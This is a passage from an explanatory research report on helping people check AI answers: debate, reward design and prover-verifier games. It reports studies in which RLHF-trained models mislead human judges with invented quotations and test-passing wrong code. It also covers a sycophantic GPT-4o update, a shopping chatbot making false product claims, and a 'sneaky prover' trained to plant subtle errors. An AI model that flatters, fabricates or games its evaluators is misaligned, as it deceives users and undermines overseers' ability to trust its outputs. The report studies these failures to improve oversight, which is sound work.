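3. In later rounds, they read what the other has written and reply.
4. The judge reads the exchange, sometimes asking questions along the way, and picks an answer.

The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

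Three teams tested debate with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds to look through the story and choose between two answers. The workers were more accurate when they saw quotations that a writer had picked to support each answer, but adding a written argument for each answer did not help.

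The same researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges, chosen for good results in a pilot, could now spend up to five minutes on each judgment, but the arguments still didn't help them answer correctly.

Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and used people as debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also hid the story but used language models as debaters. In both studies, debaters could quote passages, and the judge could see which quotations really came from the story. These are the results for human judges:

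| Experiment | What the judge could read of the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, with a time limit, plus quotations | 74.8% with quotations only | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Only what the debaters quoted | 74% with consultancy | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Only what the debaters quoted | 60% with the question only, 78% with consultancy | 88% |

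In the first row, judges could decline to answer, and the figures come from the version that gave them less reason to decline. The small drop could easily be due to chance.

The studies probably disagree mostly because their judges could read different things. Parrish and colleagues' comparison group already had quotations supporting both answers, so arguments could help only by adding something to that evidence. In the other two studies, the debate also gave judges the evidence itself. A consultant could quote the story too, but chose every quotation, so a dishonest one could hide a passage that an opponent in a debate could quote.

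The judges' errors in Michael and colleagues' study fit this account. In consultancy with human advisers, 52 per cent of errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In debates between people, 46 per cent came from the honest debater missing an important argument or piece of evidence. Better consultants may cause more errors of the first kind, while better debaters should cause fewer of the second.

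Khan and colleagues found that making debaters more persuasive raised AI judges' accuracy, while making consultants more persuasive lowered it. The debaters' skill may also explain why Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Khan and colleagues used a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, and had software choose the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument.

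Debate's advantage over consultancy may come partly from removing the effect of a judge's general willingness to accept an AI's argument, and not entirely from better discrimination. Accuracy in consultancy, like v_bal, changes when the judge's bar for accepting an answer moves. A judge with a d′ of 1.54 would be right 78 per cent of the time with a neutral bar, but only 74 per cent with a bar 0.6 lower. In a debate, a general willingness to accept arguments doesn't favour either side, because accepting one answer means rejecting the other.

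*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more demanding comparison called double consultancy, which earlier researchers found to be the strongest alternative to debate they tried. The judge hears a case for each answer, but the two advisers don't respond to each other. It resembles the two-sided explanations in Palod and colleagues' study. The judge hears both sides in debate too, so if debate beats double consultancy, the gain must come from the replies.

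### When there is nothing to quote

Recent experiments have tested debate on more ordinary questions, where no hidden story contains the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Consultancy reduced accuracy most among people who began with mainstream views, from 63.4 to 55.9 per cent.

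*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate or talked with a consultant, then chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while accuracy with consultancy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

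These figures may overstate the benefit of debate, because the debate group happened to start well below chance. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the gap in final accuracy is only a little over one standard error.

Two other groups also read a debate before discussing it. With them included, accuracy rose from roughly 48 to 59 per cent across about 324 people. This is better evidence that debate helps, but the benefit looks closer to 10 points than 16. The discussions themselves added little or nothing. Majority votes among people who had read the same debate did better and were correct in 62.5 per cent of groups.

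Reading the debates did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though that fall could be due to chance. Both started with far more correct answers than the human judges, so they had less room to improve.

A skilled debater can also win by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue about who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote some arguments, sometimes on the right side and sometimes on the wrong one, to include one of four tricks: needless length, professional jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view. Across 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to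 show which tricks worked.

The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric might have less effect. They also told the debaters not to invent facts. A debater without that rule could do more damage, especially if its opponent could not disprove the invented claims.

Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the difference may have arisen because the first two were easier.

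The average of the two figures is more worrying, because 52 per cent is about what guessing would achieve. Debate between capable models apparently gave these judges almost no help, although the wrong suspects were the innocent characters earlier readers had accused most often.

Judges who wrote that they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the other judges who explained their decisions. The judges who focused on evidence may have been more careful or had easier stories. But the result fits the other studies, where judges did best when debaters could point to something the judge could verify.

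### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, a judge can sometimes rely on a proof of 10,000 steps without understanding any of them. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a program such as Lean to check that every step follows from the rules. It resembles Fok and Weld's example of a path drawn through a maze, except that software checks it instead of a person.

The program can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. In Lean, for example, ordinary subtraction of whole numbers from zero upwards stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A mathematician who forgets this may write a formal statement that means something different from the original problem. A statement can also contain conditions that nothing satisfies. "Every whole number below 3 and above 5 is prime" has a valid proof, because there are no such numbers.

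So the judge still has to compare the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, with the intended one. They should also confirm that the proof doesn't rest on extra assumptions, which Lean can list. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who understands the problem and can read the formal language.

About 45 per cent of the papers in OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

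A proof checker would normally reject a formal proof with a sign error in one of its steps. It could miss a sign error in the theorem itself, though, if the altered theorem were also true and the proof established it. The check also covers only what has been formalised, so a paper can include a valid formal proof of one result and still contain a mistake elsewhere in its text.

About 325 of the 722 papers had code. A judge who accepted only papers with checked proofs would let through very few invalid arguments, but would also reject more than half of the papers. If nearly all 722 are correct, the hit rate would be only about 45 per cent. That standard may be sensible for a result that other work will depend on, but too strict for deciding which papers to read. For the papers without code, the judge still has to follow a written argument. Prover-verifier games try to make such arguments easier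 to check by training the writer against a weaker judge.

Formal checking also requires a precisely stated question. A programmer can sometimes specify exactly what a sorting program must do and ask for a proof that the program does it. Nobody can yet write a formal statement of "this patient has appendicitis" that a computer could prove from the medical record.

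## What to reward: approval or discrimination

Most answers will never come with a formal proof, so judges will mostly depend on explanations in ordinary language. The reward used in training partly shapes those explanations. That reward is usually human approval, and people can approve of a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one.

### Why approval pays for convincing errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Training then makes the first model more likely to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

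If a share p of the answers is correct, and approval means accepting an answer, the average reward is

pH + (1 − p)F

where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Both terms have a plus sign, so it pays to make wrong answers convincing. Getting more answers right also pays, but each extra right answer adds only H − F. As wrong answers become more convincing, that difference shrinks, and once they are as convincing as right ones, being right earns nothing extra.

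Even with a careful judge, a model rewarded for approval can gain by making wrong answers convincing. Suppose a model is right 30 times in 100, and the judge knows this and accepts any answer that is at least 50 per cent likely to be right. If only the right answers are convincing, the judge accepts 30. If the model makes 30 of its 70 wrong answers equally convincing, a convincing answer is still right half the time, so the judge accepts all 60.

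This is an example of Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how someone who controls the evidence can influence a rational audience. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) applies the theory to RLHF and points out that full disclosure is rarely the persuader's best strategy. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) notes that persuasion also adds little when the audience is already inclined to agree with the persuader. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, this judge would accept every answer without an explanation, and rewarding approval would give the model no reason to offer evidence.

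### Training for approval and testing on people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. One small model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Another wrote programs to solve coding problems. For the reading questions, the team tried two reward models, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on general chatbot preferences. The team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

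The team then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| | Wrong outputs accepted | Incorrect verdicts | Change in all outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
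| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

The models' own accuracy barely changed, so the last two columns show roughly where the extra acceptances came from. Per 100 outputs, people accepted about 11 more wrong ones and 5 fewer right ones in the first row, 8 more wrong and 1 more right in the second, and 14 more wrong and the same number of right ones in the third. If people had only become more lenient, they would have accepted more right outputs too, so they probably got worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

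The trained reading model invented more believable quotations and contradicted itself less. The programs became harder to read but passed more of the tests people thought of. In one case, the original program passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the first one its evaluator wrote. The trained model's program passed only 27 per cent of the full set but passed every test its evaluator wrote.

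### A flaw in the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) found serious problems in that paper's code. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell which answer was right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the passage, which nearly nine times out of ten didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

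Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, this time supplying the full passages and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose to about 70 per cent during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or the other reading experiment. In the programming experiment, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they doubted this explained most of the effect.

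Wen and colleagues replied that people in a hurry can't check a long document either, so a reward model without the passage is a fair stand-in for them. That is a reasonable way to imitate poor supervision, but it doesn't explain why the model in training should also lack the passage. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and better evidence about what happens when neither the model in training nor the reward model can identify the right answer, which leaves persuasion as the main thing to learn.

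### Later evidence

OpenAI had a similar problem with a released product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, but it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the ratings probably made the problem worse. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

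*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared users' approval with what they actually got. A chatbot advised simulated shoppers, who couldn't see the product details. Buying nothing scored 0, buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' satisfaction rose, but their average score fell below zero, which was worse than if they had bought nothing. In one case the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a shopper wanted, when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly found that RLHF raised satisfaction in a shopping test but also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

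A more extreme approach is to reward a model only for changing someone's mind. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, with another model as the juror. When the juror was hard to persuade, the models went from about one invented claim per trial to more than six. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable tactics, a few clean examples and penalties for bad tactics. Penalties require a way to detect bad tactics, which was easier here because each trial had a fixed list of evidence.

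Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn to stop approving a bad adviser's answers if they are told the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, people followed the assistant 67 per cent of the time if it had always been right and 21 per cent if it had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent. So approval ratings are unlikely to become more accurate over time if raters never find out which answers were right.

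### Subtracting the errors

A simple alternative gives the model +1 when the judge accepts a correct answer, −1 when the judge accepts a wrong one, and 0 when the judge rejects. The average reward is then

pH − (1 − p)F

Accepted errors now cost something. But when most answers are right, a style of explanation that tells the judge very little can still earn more:

| | Less informative style | More informative style |
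|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| d′ | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| Approval reward, 90% of answers correct | 0.945 | 0.795 |
| Signed reward, 90% correct | 0.765 | 0.735 |
| Signed reward, 50% correct | 0.025 | 0.275 |

When 90 per cent of answers are correct, the less informative style gains 0.09 by getting more right answers accepted and loses 0.06 through extra errors. The two styles tie when about 86 per cent are correct, and above that the signed reward favours the less informative one. At 90 per cent, a judge who accepted every answer unread would get a reward of 0.8, more than with either style.

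The informative style is still better here, but its readers set too high a threshold for accepting answers from such an accurate model. If they lowered it to the best level, they would accept about 99 per cent of right answers and 73 per cent of wrong ones, for a reward of 0.81.

### Balancing and subtracting a baseline

One solution is to train on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the average reward (H − F)/2. Weighting the rewards has the same effect. If 90 per cent of answers are correct, accepting a right answer adds about 0.56 to the reward and accepting a wrong one subtracts 5. Zhu and colleagues balance v_bal for the same reason.

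Balancing becomes fragile as the model improves. If only 2 answers in 100 are wrong, each accepted error carries a penalty of 25, so one mistake in the answer key could distort the training. Developers can collect more errors from harder questions or weaker models, but these may not resemble the errors the current model makes.

The balanced reward also gives explanations credit for errors that judges would have caught anyway. Suppose judges who see only the answers have a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. Their score is 0.25 without an explanation, so the informative style, which scores 0.275, adds only 0.025. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) also subtracts the score without an explanation when it measures simulatability.

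For a given answer, subtracting the baseline doesn't change which explanation earns the most reward, because every explanation loses the same amount. But if the model also chooses the answer, it could earn more by choosing right answers that look wrong at first, because they leave more room for an explanation to improve people's judgments. Developers can avoid this by settling the answer before they score the explanation.

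### Scoring the judge's probability

Even the balanced reward changes when judges move their bar. A better method asks the judge for a probability q that the answer is right, and gives the model the Brier penalty (q − o)², where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is smallest when q equals p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The model does best by bringing the judge's estimate as close as possible to the truth, whether that means raising or lowering it.

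For example, suppose half the answers are right, and a judge who knows this gives each one a probability of 0.5 before reading any explanation:

| Effect of the explanations | q for right answers | q for wrong answers | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Every answer looks more convincing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Right and wrong answers look different | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

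Making every answer more convincing now lowers the model's reward by 0.09, while helping the judge tell right answers from wrong ones raises it by 0.21. But the judge needs to know in advance what share of the answers are right. If judges started by giving every answer a 0.3 chance of being right, the model could earn a reward by moving all their estimates towards 0.5, without telling them anything about individual answers.

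The closest precedent is *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024). Its model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader used the paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. During training, the reader was a small model. When people later read the paragraphs, their forecasts were much better calibrated than when they read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and at least as accurate. But the researchers told people to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment mostly tested whether the text conveyed the model's confidence rather than whether it helped them check an answer.

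All proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities in theory, but the choice of rule also matters in practice. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model using five of these rules to score the model's own forecasts, and the versions differed in both calibration and discrimination.

### Questions without an answer key

All these rewards require someone to know which answers are right, and people most need help with questions where nobody does.

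Only the training requires known answers, though. Developers can use questions that they know the answers to but the judges couldn't answer themselves. They can also use questions about the future, since nobody can answer them when the model writes its explanation and the answers become known later. The forecasting study used news events 7 to 90 days ahead.

Simulated outcomes are another option. Liang and colleagues had a model simulate what happened after each purchase and showed the result to the raters, also models, before they rated the chatbot. The simulated outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating didn't raise its ratings. Shoppers' average score rose above zero, and a study with real people also found better outcomes and higher satisfaction. But someone still has to give the simulator the facts, such as which televisions have 8K resolution.

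*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) avoids the need for an answer key by using a judge model's calibrated probability as the reward. This still rewards approval, though from a better-informed judge. A convincing wrong answer would still earn a high reward, and a judge that is well calibrated on current answers may become less so once a model is trained to raise its estimates.

Rewarding a model for people's approval requires no known answers only because the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Rewarding it for helping people tell right answers from wrong does require them, and the main uncertainty is whether a model that learns to expose its errors on questions with known answers will also do so on questions without them.

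### Signalling by style

A model could earn a good score without offering any evidence. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) warns that when an explainer and its reader are models trained together, the explainer may learn a trivial code, such as a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones. With human judges, the obvious code is to sound sure of right answers and hesitant about wrong ones, a behavior that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues deliberately trained for.

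A confidence score can convey doubt more simply than an explanation, so the reward should use a different baseline, in which the judge sees both the answer and the model's confidence. Sounding sure or unsure would then add little to the reward, and the model would have to supply other information the judge can use.

Developers can also bring in judges who took no part in the training, and so wouldn't understand an arbitrary code, and have another model rewrite every explanation in the same tone. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* separates explanations that give away the model's output on their own from those that don't, then averages the benefit across the two groups. *Evaluating Explanations* questions whether averaging solves the problem, so it would be safer to report the groups separately. Some signals would remain after these steps, for instance if a model were thorough when right and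 brief when wrong.

### Answers the model knows are wrong

If a model can tell that its answer is wrong, it should give a different answer instead of explaining the error well. A scoring rule alone doesn't encourage this, because a wrong answer that the judge confidently rejects gets a perfect score.

The remedy is to add a reward for being right:

o − (q − o)²

A right answer then gets a reward of 1 − (1 − q)², which is never below 0, and a wrong answer gets −q², which is never above 0. So a wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a right one, whatever the judge thinks.

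*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this formula with the model's own stated confidence as q. If the model is honest, its average reward is p², so it does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper rule has this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certainly wrong. On questions that require combining several paragraphs, the area under the curve for the model's confidence was 0.69 after training with the Brier penalty and 0.50 after training for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62 and 63 per cent.

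Rewarding correctness alone isn't enough. When Wen and colleagues tried it, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer extra errors than after training for approval. But the arguments on the reading questions were generally unconvincing, and many readers answered that they weren't sure.

Models also make errors they don't recognise. Wei and colleagues asked their prosecutor models whether claims the models had invented were true. With more training, the models accepted more of the same claims as true. An explanation may still help a judge catch such an error, as in the earlier penicillin example. Sometimes a model's best answer has only a 40 per cent chance of being right. The model then has no better answer to give, and the judge needs to see why this one is doubtful.

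### Errors with different costs

A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening, while a wrong drug dose can kill. If accepting an error does k times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good, the signed reward becomes

pH − k(1 − p)F

When 90 per cent of answers are correct, the informative style in the earlier example scores higher if k is above 1.5. Balancing the data is no more neutral than any other choice of k. In this case it ranks styles exactly as k = 9 does, so a developer who does this is in effect assuming that accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

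Scoring probabilities means we don't have to choose one k for everybody, because each organisation can set its own bar for accepting answers. A hospital can require 99 per cent where a film site accepts 60. The Brier penalty suits this because it covers every possible bar. For a bar at t, let the loss be t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one, which makes t the best place for the bar. Averaged over all bars from 0 to 1, the loss is q²/2 for a wrong answer and (1 − q)²/2 for a right one, which is half the Brier penalty.

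A developer who knows that most users will set a high bar can choose a proper rule that gives more weight to high bars. The developer can also multiply the penalty on questions that matter more than others within the same use, as a dose matters more than a spelling. The judge's best estimate is still the true probability, as long as the multiplier depends on the question and not on whether the answer is right.

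## Experiments in training for checkable explanations

Training on any of these rewards takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so researchers have tried using a smaller, weaker AI model as the judge. They hope that people can also check the explanations that such a model can check. The main test of this with people used grade-school mathematics, and its results are encouraging but easy to overstate.

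### A game between a prover and a verifier

The idea comes from Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They borrowed it from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a verifier with little computing power checks the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. In their game, both are neural networks. The verifier gets a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover gets one whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no.

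For example, the question might be whether a picture contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learns to check that spot. If there is no plus sign, the prover sends the coordinates of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier rejects it.

The outcome depends on the order in which the two choose their strategies. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn from any difference between the prover's messages in yes cases and no cases. The prover then does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, which Anil and colleagues call flooding the zone. If the verifier commits first, it can choose a rule that only real evidence satisfies, such as "accept only if there is a plus sign at these coordinates", and the prover has to supply that evidence. When both choose at once, good rules are stable, but ignoring the prover is also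 a stable strategy for the verifier.

Anil and colleagues also trained verifiers alongside provers that always cooperated. Those verifiers were easy to deceive because their training had included no deceptive provers.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models at OpenAI. Their prover solved school mathematics problems in writing, and a much smaller verifier scored how likely each solution was to be right. They wanted two properties:

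- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are right, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same kind that is trying to fool it.

Soundness is stricter than a low false-alarm rate, which usually covers only the mistakes a model happens to make. No real model satisfies either property perfectly, so the researchers looked for a verifier that accepted the helpful prover's right solutions at a high rate and resisted a limited set of attacks.

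One model played both provers, with different instructions. As the sneaky prover, it had to work a subtle flaw into the solution without pointing it out. Each round of training went as follows:

1. The verifier studies equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to one half of the problems, and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover, in a randomly chosen role, writes several solutions to each problem in the other half.
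3. Reinforcement learning makes the solutions that suit the role, and convince the verifier, more likely.
4. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
5. The next round starts with fresh copies of both models, but the verifier's study material now includes solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.

The last step trains the verifier on the tricks that fooled earlier verifiers. In later rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to produce wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

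The sneaky prover's errors also became subtler. In the first round, it calculated the length of an exam by adding 45 and 90 to get 110, multiplying 3 by 60 to get 150, and subtracting one from the other to get 33. In a later round, it worked out the cost of painting a flat in clear, orderly steps, but divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. This error raised the amount of paint needed from three gallons to four, and each flatmate's share of the cost from $75 to $100.

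### A reward that depends on the role

The reward that worked best is called signed relative convincingness. Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ the same score minus the average for all the solutions in the batch, which answer the same problem in the same role. Then

reward = V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution suits the role

reward = −V′ if V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't suit the role

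reward = −1 if V′ is 0 or below

A right solution suits the helpful role, and a wrong one suits the sneaky role. Here is how the reward would treat an invented batch of four solutions with an average score of 1:

| Solution | V | V′ | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 3 | 2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
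| Right, unconvincing | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover gets the most reward for a solution that is both right and convincing. But it gets more reward for a fairly convincing wrong solution than for an unconvincing right one. This departs from the theory behind the method, in which any solution that fits the prover's role should get more reward than any that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose to prioritize convincingness because training went better that way.

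They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave V for a solution that suited the prover's role and a fixed −2 for any other. The two provers soon developed recognisable styles, so the verifier could separate right solutions from wrong ones without checking the mathematics. A very small model could tell the two provers apart throughout this training. With the signed reward, it could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round but barely better than chance in the last. A sneaky prover that imitates the other prover well therefore also helps by making it harder for the verifier to rely on style.

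A third version had no roles and used V alone as the reward, which is the approval reward with a model in place of the person. In each round, the researchers trained the prover until fewer than 20 per cent of its solutions were right, while it kept receiving reward from the verifier's scores. Retraining the verifier on these failures usually delayed the prover's next collapse, but in a small pilot, how accurately people judged the solutions did not change significantly over three rounds.

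### What people could check in 45 seconds

In the main human test, 75 paid contractors judged whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments. They showed each person equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training, so someone who accepted everything would score 50 per cent. They left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

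For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the prover only to get the right answer. It became much more accurate, but people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. The solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were mostly unintelligible. In the prover-verifier game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions with each round.

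By the end of training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they judged the starting model's, so the training hadn't made explanations easier to check. It did make the model more accurate, without the loss of legibility that came from training for correctness alone. That is still useful, because developers will train for accuracy anyway.

A change in the problems is unlikely to explain the improvement. For each model, the test used only problems for which it had produced both right and wrong solutions, so a more accurate model's problems tended to be harder. People still did better in later rounds. But harder problems could explain part of the decline after correctness-only training, since that model was the most accurate.

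The decline may also be due to length. A reader with 45 seconds may not finish a solution that works the problem three times, even if every line is clear, so the test can't distinguish solutions that are hard to follow from those that are merely long. Giving some people five minutes would help distinguish them. Shorter solutions would be useful even if length explained the whole decline, because a busy reviewer may have no more time than the contractors did.

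The grading may also have understated how well people judged garbled solutions. The training counted a solution as right if its final answer was right, but the contractors had instructions to judge the whole solution. If the researchers graded the contractors by the final answer too, they would have marked them wrong for rejecting a right answer because of a faulty step. Correctness-only training rewards only the final answer, so it may have produced more solutions with right answers and faulty steps.

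The test had no condition in which people saw only the answer, so it compares styles of solution but doesn't show how much any of them helped. Adults can solve many of these problems themselves with a little more time.

### The warning about sneaky solutions

The paper's abstract also states that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This result comes from an earlier pilot with only 10 people, who had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have caused the whole decline, or practice could have hidden some of it. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed for this reason.

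Kirchner and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the small verifier is a fair stand-in for people, because errors that were harder for it to spot were also harder for them. But if the decline is real, it would also mean that people became easier to fool while the verifier became harder to fool. After every round, the verifier was trained on the sneaky prover's earlier attempts to fool it. The contractors got no similar training and weren't told which of their verdicts were right.

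Soundness for people therefore remains largely untested. The main experiment shows that people can judge a model meant to help them, including when it makes mistakes, but not that they could catch a similar model meant to mislead them.

### How large the verifier should be

The main verifier took about a thousandth as much computing power to train as the prover. Training went similarly with verifiers that used up to about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier that used a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced rambling nonsense. In one solution, a question about a father's age became a question about an amount of money.

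A verifier as large as the prover didn't work either. The prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They add that better training settings might have made both extremes of verifier size work.

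Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Separately trained sneaky provers could fool the thousandth-size verifier until the fourth round after the first, but they could not fool the hundredth-size verifier after the first round within the 8,000 training steps allowed.

Nobody knows what size of verifier developers should use to stand in for a person. The right size could also change with the subject, because a nurse and a mathematician would need help with different things. Zhu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between AI judges and students, even on problems both could understand.

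### Separating the solver from the explainer

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively. A loss that large would be hard to justify in most uses, because even if people caught more of the errors, they would have more problems left to solve themselves.

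Kim and Lee avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then leave it fixed. A translator then rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, and must keep the solver's answer. They call a translator faithful if it keeps that answer, whether or not its text describes how the solver reached it. In this report's terms, the translator writes a post-hoc explanation. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and receives the correct answer so that it can avoid it.

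They tested the method with Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on grade-school problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time, so its accuracy had to be almost the same as the solver's. The 22.3 per cent figure is a less reliable guide to the legibility tax, because in Kim and Lee's version of the earlier method the prover wrote its proof without first reasoning through the problem. They acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the prover's low accuracy.

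More importantly, Kim and Lee did not test the translations with people. The translations became shorter and more structured over two rounds, and the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round. But a tidy explanation can be just as convincing when the answer is wrong, and a translator that must keep the solver's answer will have to explain wrong ones too, as happened more than four times in ten in this experiment.

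The reward is supposed to deal with this by penalising the translator for being convincing when the solver is wrong. The translator writes four versions of each solution, and their verifier scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For an invented set of scores, the published formula gives these rewards if every version keeps the solver's answer:

| Rescaled score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
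|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
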